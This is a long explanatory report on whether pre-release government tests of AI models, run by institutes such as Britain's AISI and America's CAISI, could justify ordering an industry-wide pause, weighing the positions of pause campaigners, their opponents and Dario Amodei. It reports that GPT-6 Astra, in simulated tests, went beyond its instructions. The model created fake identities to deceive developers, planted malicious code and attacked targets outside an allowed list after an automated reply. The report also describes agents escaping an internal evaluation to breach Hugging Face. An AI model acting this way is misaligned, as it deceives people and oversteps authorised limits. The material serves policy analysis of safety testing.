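# Whether government tests of AI models before release can justify ordering an industry-wide pause

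## How governments test AI models before release, and what a pause order would be

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before its developer releases it to customers. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have run such tests since 2024, and developers take part voluntarily. The institutes concentrate on frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a chemical weapon, and for behaviour that goes against a model's instructions.

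Some recent test results have been alarming enough to raise the question of whether a result could ever justify a government order that stops every frontier developer, including those whose models nobody tested. No government appears to have issued such an order. Whether a government could justify one depends partly on what these tests are and partly on what "stop" means.

### The two institutes and their agreements

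The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. When it founded the institute, the UK government said it was doing the testing itself because companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and because tests that touch on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. By early 2024 AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, following an agreement on testing at the Bletchley summit. That April it ran its first broad exercise on publicly available models, which covered hacking, chemistry and biology, protective measures, and the ability to act autonomously.

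Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It has had three names in about three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and, since autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came shortly after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* recorded the new name that October. This section uses the name CAISI because the relevant agreements all predate the latest change.

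American testers get access to models through agreements with the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release and planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

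On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's directives. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, so the number of true pre-deployment evaluations may be lower.

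### One evaluation from access to publication

For example, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, would attack real outside targets during a hacking exercise. Several AI systems had recently done this in exercises that their developers meant to be contained.

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so its access to their models rested on consent. A released model has safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests. One example is a classifier, a program that screens a model's activity and blocks attempts at hacking. The version tested may lack these safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. American testers often do the same, and NIST reports that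 developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards.

AISI simulated the exercise with Petri, a tool that uses other language models to play out the entire scenario, so no command reached a real system. GPT-6 Astra was instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it went well beyond those instructions by creating fake identities to deceive software developers, posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and putting malicious code into open-source software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5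 in none.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to restrict the model to a list of local parts of the environment. The model still occasionally carried out a complete attack on targets outside that list. It often sent a request for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes proceeded as though a person had approved. AISI's main reservation about these results was that the model may have detected signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

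That was a test for loss of control, the danger that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it in ways they cannot reliably stop. Tests of hacking ability instead give the model a hard target to reach. AISI's newest published example, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), used a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) called Zero Energy. AISI built it to resemble the defended network of a company doing sensitive research, and chose not to plant any way in. The models began on a computer with access to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account.

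AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardened cyber range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

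Tests in biology and chemistry usually measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do alone. AISI keeps its methods confidential, but there is a public American example, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at around 67%. More worryingly, FedScoop reported that when models recognised a question as open to misuse, they answered it anyway in most cases.

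Any such score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. One example is giving a model fifteen hours to complete a break-in after it has failed in one hour. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. For instance, a scaffold can pass the model's commands to a test computer and return the results. AISI acknowledged that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human directing the model could have improved the Zero Energy results, which it presents as a minimum.

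A test can miss a real danger (a false negative) or indicate one that is absent or too small to justify the response (a false positive). Testers with a weak scaffold might conclude that a model cannot breach a network, when a criminal with a stronger scaffold could breach it using the same model. Conversely, a model might breach a secure network only because the testers had accidentally left a way in. Something a little like this happened in Zero Energy, where a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip a stage of the attack that AISI had meant them to complete. AISI itself disclosed the mistake, and nobody has shown that the models would have failed without it.

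After testing, the developer receives the findings. The UK government describes this as a partnership in which companies use AISI's results to strengthen their safeguards. techUK (2024), a trade body, explained early on that AISI would publish only some of its results, for commercial and security reasons, and did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe". AISI published a full technical report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, after the model's public release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had recently stopped publishing its reports.

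An evaluation produces advice to a company, plus whatever the institute chooses to publish. AISI, at least, did not design its evaluations to be the basis for a binding government order.

### Executive Order 14409

The main American rule on early access is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under Section 3, agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners.

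The arrangement is narrower than the headlines suggested. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon falls outside it unless the model is also good at breaking into computers. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which can be well before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and an earlier draft provided for 90, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* noted.

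Section 3(c) of the order also rules out reading these provisions as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) says the government gains no power to approve or block a launch. Even if a test produced a very bad result early in the 30-day window, nothing in the order would let the government stop the release once the window ended.

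Agencies may also have informal power over developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raised the possibility that agencies would use the review period to impose soft mandates or extract concessions. Secrecy makes this harder for outsiders to judge. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a related weakness, which is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error.

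The US government took several steps on AI in the autumn, but they mostly changed which people and offices work together. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A week later, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

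In the latest step, on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these steps created a power to order a halt. There are proposals for such a power, including a call from a group of business leaders, reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

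### What a government could halt

A halt order is a binding government order to stop releasing, running or training one or more models. People use "pause" for at least four different kinds of halt order, and the most drastic would need much stronger evidence than the mildest.

The mildest order is to delay one release. The testers have examined that model, customers do not yet depend on it, and the developer can use the delay to fix the fault. Withdrawing a model already on sale is more disruptive because businesses have built on it. If the developer has published the model for download, withdrawal may not work at all, because the copies remain. The closest real case to a pause order, the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, also applied to particular models.

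An order stopping one developer also covers models that the testers may never have seen. A bad score on a single model is weak support for such an order. Evidence about how the company works, such as repeated failures to keep its own experiments contained, would be stronger. An industry-wide pause binds every frontier developer, including companies with clean records and untested models.

Which activity the order stops matters just as much. A pause on release would still let the developer use its new model internally, so it would do little to prevent a repeat of some of the worst recent incidents. In July 2026, autonomous agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A pause on running the models might have prevented the breach, but an order against selling them to customers would not have.

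A pause on training would prevent developers from creating more capable models. Pre-deployment evaluations are an awkward basis for such an order because they measure models that already exist. To justify the order, a government would have to argue that the last few models grew more dangerous in a certain way and that the next will probably continue the trend. It could cite the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations, but that evidence covers only three models from one company.

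### From a test result to an industry-wide pause

A government must establish five things to justify ordering every frontier developer to stop because one model did something dangerous in a test. Any one of them can be false even if the other four are true, and the two AISI tests show how.

1. The measurement is right. The model really has the ability or tendency that the testers report. A mistake in the set-up, like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, can inflate a result, and poor elicitation can hide a danger completely.
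2. The result reflects danger in the real world. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders watching for intruders, some standard Windows protections were off, and the network was smaller and tidier than most companies' networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.
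3. Safeguards do not contain the danger. AISI ran both tests with safeguards disabled. The results therefore leave open how often the public version would do the same, and OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block exactly this behaviour.
4. Other developers' models share the danger. Zero Energy involved only OpenAI models, and even among those GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. A benchmark like DualChem, which Scale ran on some 30 models, offers better evidence on this point than a long and expensive test of one or two.
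5. A pause would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost. Defenders use these models too. Executive Order 14409 itself directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A halt that kept the newest models from them, while criminals went on using the ones already in circulation, could leave them worse off.

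An official can be fairly confident in each of the five claims but much less confident that all of them are true. Suppose the official is 80% sure of each claim, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 90% for each, it is about 59%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the claim about cost is partly a value judgement that tests can't settle. A pause could still be justified at 33%, since a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe may be reason enough to act.

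If one step in the argument for an industry-wide pause fails, a narrower order can still be justified. If GPT-6 Astra proved dangerous with its safeguards on and no rival's model did, there would still be a case for holding back GPT-6 Astra, but not for stopping the whole industry.

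## Three answers to whether test results can justify a pause

People give three main answers to whether a government test could justify stopping every frontier developer. Campaigners for a pause think a finding of danger in one model can be enough. Opponents of government approval for AI think no test can justify this, and that society should build up its defences instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to be able to block a particular model, but not to halt the industry.

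Only the campaigners argue for an industry-wide pause. They include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that "pacing" AI does not mean "stopping" it, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. By July, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, without asking for a slowdown now, had signed an appeal for the US government to support international ways of slowing frontier AI if that became necessary, according to Inc. Russia.

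### A dangerous finding can be enough

Calls for a government-ordered pause predate the government institutes that test AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the letter for lacking most of the technical detail and not explaining exactly where developers should pause, according to Inc. Russia.

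The signatories had no government test results to cite. They set their threshold at the most capable model of the day, and today's campaigners still mostly set theirs without tests. PauseAI wants an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. In 2025, MIRI's technical governance team proposed an international agreement that would cap the computing power used in training and have inspectors track AI chips. Such a cap would apply to a developer regardless of how well its model did in tests.

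ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, comes closer to basing restrictions on test results. Among other things, it would forbid developers to build AI systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and a test can show that a model has this ability. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That ban would not need a test result to take effect, but a regulator would still need some kind of test to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

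So these groups would stop the industry with or without a bad result from a government institute. They can still argue that a bad result is enough, and the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The worst harms an advanced AI could do, such as helping to start a pandemic or escaping human control for good, cannot be undone.
2. A test can show that a model has the abilities or tendencies for such a harm before it causes one.
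3. Nobody knows how to make safeguards reliable enough for a harm of that size.
4. Rival developers reach the same abilities within months, so stopping one company mostly changes who gets there first.
5. The only stronger evidence would be a real incident, and waiting for that means waiting for the harm.
6. Conclusion: a government with such a finding should stop every frontier developer until somebody shows how to continue safely.

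The fourth premise matters most because it turns a finding about one model into a reason to stop companies whose models nobody tested. Amodei gives it some support when he says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was explaining why a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but a campaigner can use the same point to argue that stopping Anthropic alone would achieve little.

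However, if the rivals are months behind, the government has months to test their models and could block each one that fails. Campaigners can reply that this would be too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. That is a good objection to relying on tests just before release, but it also supports testing earlier, which a government could do without stopping everyone.

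The fifth premise is too strong, because even a minor incident can evidently serve as a warning. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet it changed minds. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named it as one of two things that had convinced him AI progress must slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI.

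Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote in an earlier essay that Congress can take several years to act. If he is right about both, a government that started writing its pause law after the first small incident would finish long after the first large one. This is a reason to create the legal power early, even if no test so far would justify using it.

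Amodei doesn't support a pause, but he has also weakened one of the better objections to it, which is that there would be nothing useful to do with the extra time. He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense for that reason, because models were then too simple to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI's behaviour matches what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A campaigner would ask why companies should keep building stronger models during that time.

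### A bad result is a reason to build defences

The opponents of government approval don't all agree with each other about how powerful AI will become. They include David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar in 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their combined case is:

1. Tests of AI models are too immature to predict harm, which depends heavily on who uses a model and what defences they meet.
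2. If a bad result can stop a release, developers must in practice wait for permission, and the queue slows everybody down.
3. The delay favours large companies, which can afford the paperwork, and China, whose developers an American order does not bind.
4. Society can reduce the same dangers by strengthening its defences, which also work against models that no government has tested.
5. Conclusion: a bad result is a reason to strengthen defences, not to stop developers.

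Sacks calls the queue in the second premise a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences. Thierer has defended a more general version of the argument for over a decade under the name "permissionless innovation". He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, with regulators responding to harms as they appear.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the best argument for the first premise. They give the example of a criminal who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't determine whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). The harm depends on what happens next, so email filters and web browsers are better places to stop it. On this view, testing the model alone misses much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. They also argue that keeping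 powerful AI in few hands creates single points of failure, and that society should aim for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from misuse.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, agreed that AI risk management was in its infancy and that premature regulation could obstruct progress. But he also thought that mature methods could take decades to develop and that moving too slowly might mean tolerating high risks, so he recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them. By this reasoning, the immaturity of the science is a reason not to treat one test as final, but a weaker reason not to act on tests at all.

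The premise also weakens over time. Amodei held a similar view in 2023 and 2024, when he thought a detailed AI law would probably impose pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules.

Later evidence also points away from Sacks's view that AI is improving gradually. In October 2025 he saw a "goldilocks" situation of steady improvements and healthy competition, according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). A year later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. METR's researchers attributed much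 of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are just part of what people do, and only one company, which had invited METR in.

Of the arguments in this case, President Trump uses the one about China most. He has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-month American pause like the one the 2023 letter asked for would use up between half and all of that lead. A six-week delay to one model would use up an eighth to a quarter of it, and only for one company. The China argument is therefore strong against a long pause that binds only Americans, but much weaker against blocking a single model for a few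 weeks.

Amodei would answer the China problem by widening America's lead. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and protect American models better against theft. He argues that this would give American companies room to be more careful.

The argument depends most on the premise about defences. Without it, the other premises show only that stopping developers has large drawbacks, which a government might reasonably accept to prevent a catastrophe. The premise is most convincing for hacking. A bank that fixes a fault in its software is protected against every attacker who would have used that fault, whether the attacker has an American model, a Chinese one or none.

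This argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because even a fast vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. It is weaker still when a developer loses control of a model it uses only internally, because the people who would need to defend themselves may not know the model exists.

### Block the model, not the industry

Amodei's position has changed in stages, and each version gives the government more power than the last. He first set it out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, where he compared frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people when companies design them badly. He proposed mandatory third-party testing for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three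 dangers grow faster.

If a model posed unacceptable risks in one of those areas, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four risks and to add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could be a government agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

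His second proposal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on 30 November and reaches inside the companies. The argument behind both proposals is:

1. How dangerous an AI system is depends heavily on how its developer builds it, protects it and decides whether to hold it back.
2. Independent testers can tell whether a particular model is safe enough.
3. Developers will not always hold back a dangerous model voluntarily, and one careless company is enough to endanger the public.
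4. Stopping everyone would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.
5. Conclusion: a government should be able to block a particular model under a defined procedure, but should not order a general stop.

Aviation illustrates the conclusion well. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, regulators around the world grounded that model in March 2019, while other aircraft kept flying. Aviation is a weaker example of how much a test can do by itself, because regulators had already certified the 737 MAX and grounded it because of the crashes.

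The November essay lists five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Two of the principles would mainly produce evidence. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. They would also have to let in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, an arrangement Amodei compares to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

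The other three principles would let a government order a halt or delay. Under the first, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that the authorities would have to follow a clearly defined procedure.

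The next proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A developer that finishes a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is already trying a voluntary 14-day version.

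This is mild compared with a pause. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations of models a year to help build their successors, and a 90-day wait would allow about four. A large enough gain in ability would trigger the wait even if no one had found anything wrong, and the 60 to 90 days would give people time to look for problems.

The last principle comes nearest to an industry-wide pause. An agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he suggests CAISSI, the American testing centre, could set the thresholds but proposes no values for them.

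If the leading models of five companies all crossed a threshold and none had good enough safeguards, the agency could block all five. Every frontier developer would then have stopped without anyone ordering a general pause. Unlike in the campaigners' version, testers would have examined each model, and each company could restart as soon as it fixed its own.

Amodei's case therefore relies most on his first premise, that careful building makes a model safe enough. If the danger comes from something all current methods share, approving models one at a time will either block every model or let through some whose faults the testers missed. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The AI newsletter thezvi objected that he doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. It also asked who would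 enforce the tests and audits, since the major developers already test their models before release.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as people become more capable and confidence in safety measures grows. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards.

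Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei in one respect. Amodei would block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, so a developer with good enough safeguards could continue. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it became much smarter than people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is a reason to limit ability itself, and such a limit would have to apply to every developer to be of much use.

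One proposal is to set the thresholds using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the pieces of text that actually come next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

Perplexity is an attractive measure for a regulator because it is a single number that doesn't depend on how well testers write their prompts. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text, count its pieces in the same way, and the text wasn't in either model's training data. Perplexity also measures general ability rather than danger, so a model that follows its instructions could have the same score as one that attacks outside computers. This may be why OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the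 first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing.

Altman and Brockman do not say who would set or enforce the limits, and Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI's earlier statements don't settle the question either. In June 2026 Altman and the company's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). In July the company opposed direct government regulation of AI models and preferred independent industry bodies, according to Inc. Russia. By September Altman had welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements. OpenAI supports some kind of slowdown, but it has not said which government body, if any, should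 be able to order one because of a test result.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. Critics accuse Anthropic of this more than they accuse any other AI company. In October 2025, Sacks accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Albergotti reported.

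Albergotti replied that Amodei and Clark aren't faking their concern, and that the two sides really disagree about what AI is. That may well be true, but it answers only the charge about motives, because a sincere company can still propose rules that happen to keep its competitors out.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues, according to Freedom Bunker, that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams will let them write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's law would partly address this by exempting smaller developers. But a startup would lose the exemption once it had nearly caught up with the leaders, which is when they would most like to see it delayed.

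Others worry about who would do the testing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, claims that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Such ties are a good reason to check an auditor's independence, but they don't show that Anthropic controls what the auditor finds. They also matter much less if a government institute does the testing itself.

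People who want stricter control of AI companies are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Investors evidently did not think the delay would be very damaging, although Amodei's essay also contained good news about the company's software.

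The best evidence for Amodei's good faith is that he opposes two things a company would probably ask for if it wanted regulation for its own protection: a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the safety rules.

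In July, Altman said the hard part was finding a way to slow down that would not let the largest developers shut out competitors or look like collusion between them. He also thought some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

The charge fits the pause campaigners less well, because they have no AI models to sell. But an industry-wide pause on training could still help the leading company, which would keep the best model on the market until the pause ended. Capture matters when deciding who should write the rules and run the tests, but it is not evidence about whether a particular result is correct. For example, AISI's findings about GPT-6 Astra are no less accurate because Anthropic might benefit from them.

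### Where the three positions part

The deepest disagreement is about where the danger lies. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations, and all three sides could accept its figures. A pause campaigner would see the finding as a warning about how every frontier developer builds AI. Under Amodei's approach, it would be a fault in one model, which OpenAI should fix before anyone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor would conclude that the people who maintain open-source software need better ways to spot malicious code.

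They also disagree about how much warning there will be. If AI causes small accidents for years before it can cause a large one, governments can respond to each accident and improve their defences. If that period is closer to the 6 to 12 months Amodei fears, a test may be the last useful warning.

Amodei and the campaigners also disagree about China, but it isn't clear how much. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if China stopped too. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with the campaigners is mostly about diplomacy. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether careful companies can build powerful AI safely, which no treaty would resolve.

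A pause also raises the question of who can be trusted to order it. Le Pogam's other objection to Amodei is that he has a detailed plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Within three weeks the government had decided to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). An industry-wide pause would give officials far more power than that, so anyone campaigning for one has to trust them more than Amodei does.

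Finally, the three positions differ on what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Pause campaigners want developers to stop until somebody shows that continuing is safe, while Thierer wants them to continue until somebody shows harm. Amodei's June essay contains both ideas. He says in one place that the government should block models that do not meet high standards of safety, and in another that it should be able to block a model if it is determined to present unacceptable risks. A model with inconclusive test results would be blocked under the first wording but could be released under the second.

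## What a short test can miss

A model that breaks into a simulated network has proved it can, but failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or a different instruction. Test scores are therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, which may be much greater. This is a bigger problem for Amodei's approach, which lets a developer continue after a reassuring result, than for a campaigner who wants to act on a worrying one.

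### Why models can do more than their scores

The most obvious reason tests miss things is lack of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers still tend to get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

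Extra computers only partly make up for a short testing period. Testers can run a hundred attempts at once, but to improve a test they have to find out why attempts failed, change something and try again. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours, so a week allows about four such rounds and the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 allow about 17, not counting time to read the results. With more time, testers could also design tests for the particular model and fix bugs in their tests, which Charnock and colleagues expect to reduce both false positives and false negatives.

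Testers spend some of that time on the scaffold. During a long task, a model can reach the limit on how much text it can process at once. A scaffold can solve this by replacing the earlier steps with a summary. Without that feature, a model may stop partway through an attack it could have finished. Outside testers also start with less experience of a new model than the company that built it. For a test in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. A tester without such help could spend much of a short test learning what the developer already knows.

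The best-measured cause is the computing power a model gets for each attempt. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models' time horizon on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a given reliability (here 80%). When the institute raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, with no change to the models themselves.

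AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. In AISI's tests, success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 percentage points. A government could easily set its threshold between those two success rates. If it chose 20%, this model would pass a test with 10 million tokens and fail one with 15 million.

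AISI paid about $10 on average, and never more than $60, for a single attempt at its 50-million-token limit. But the total cost builds up because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

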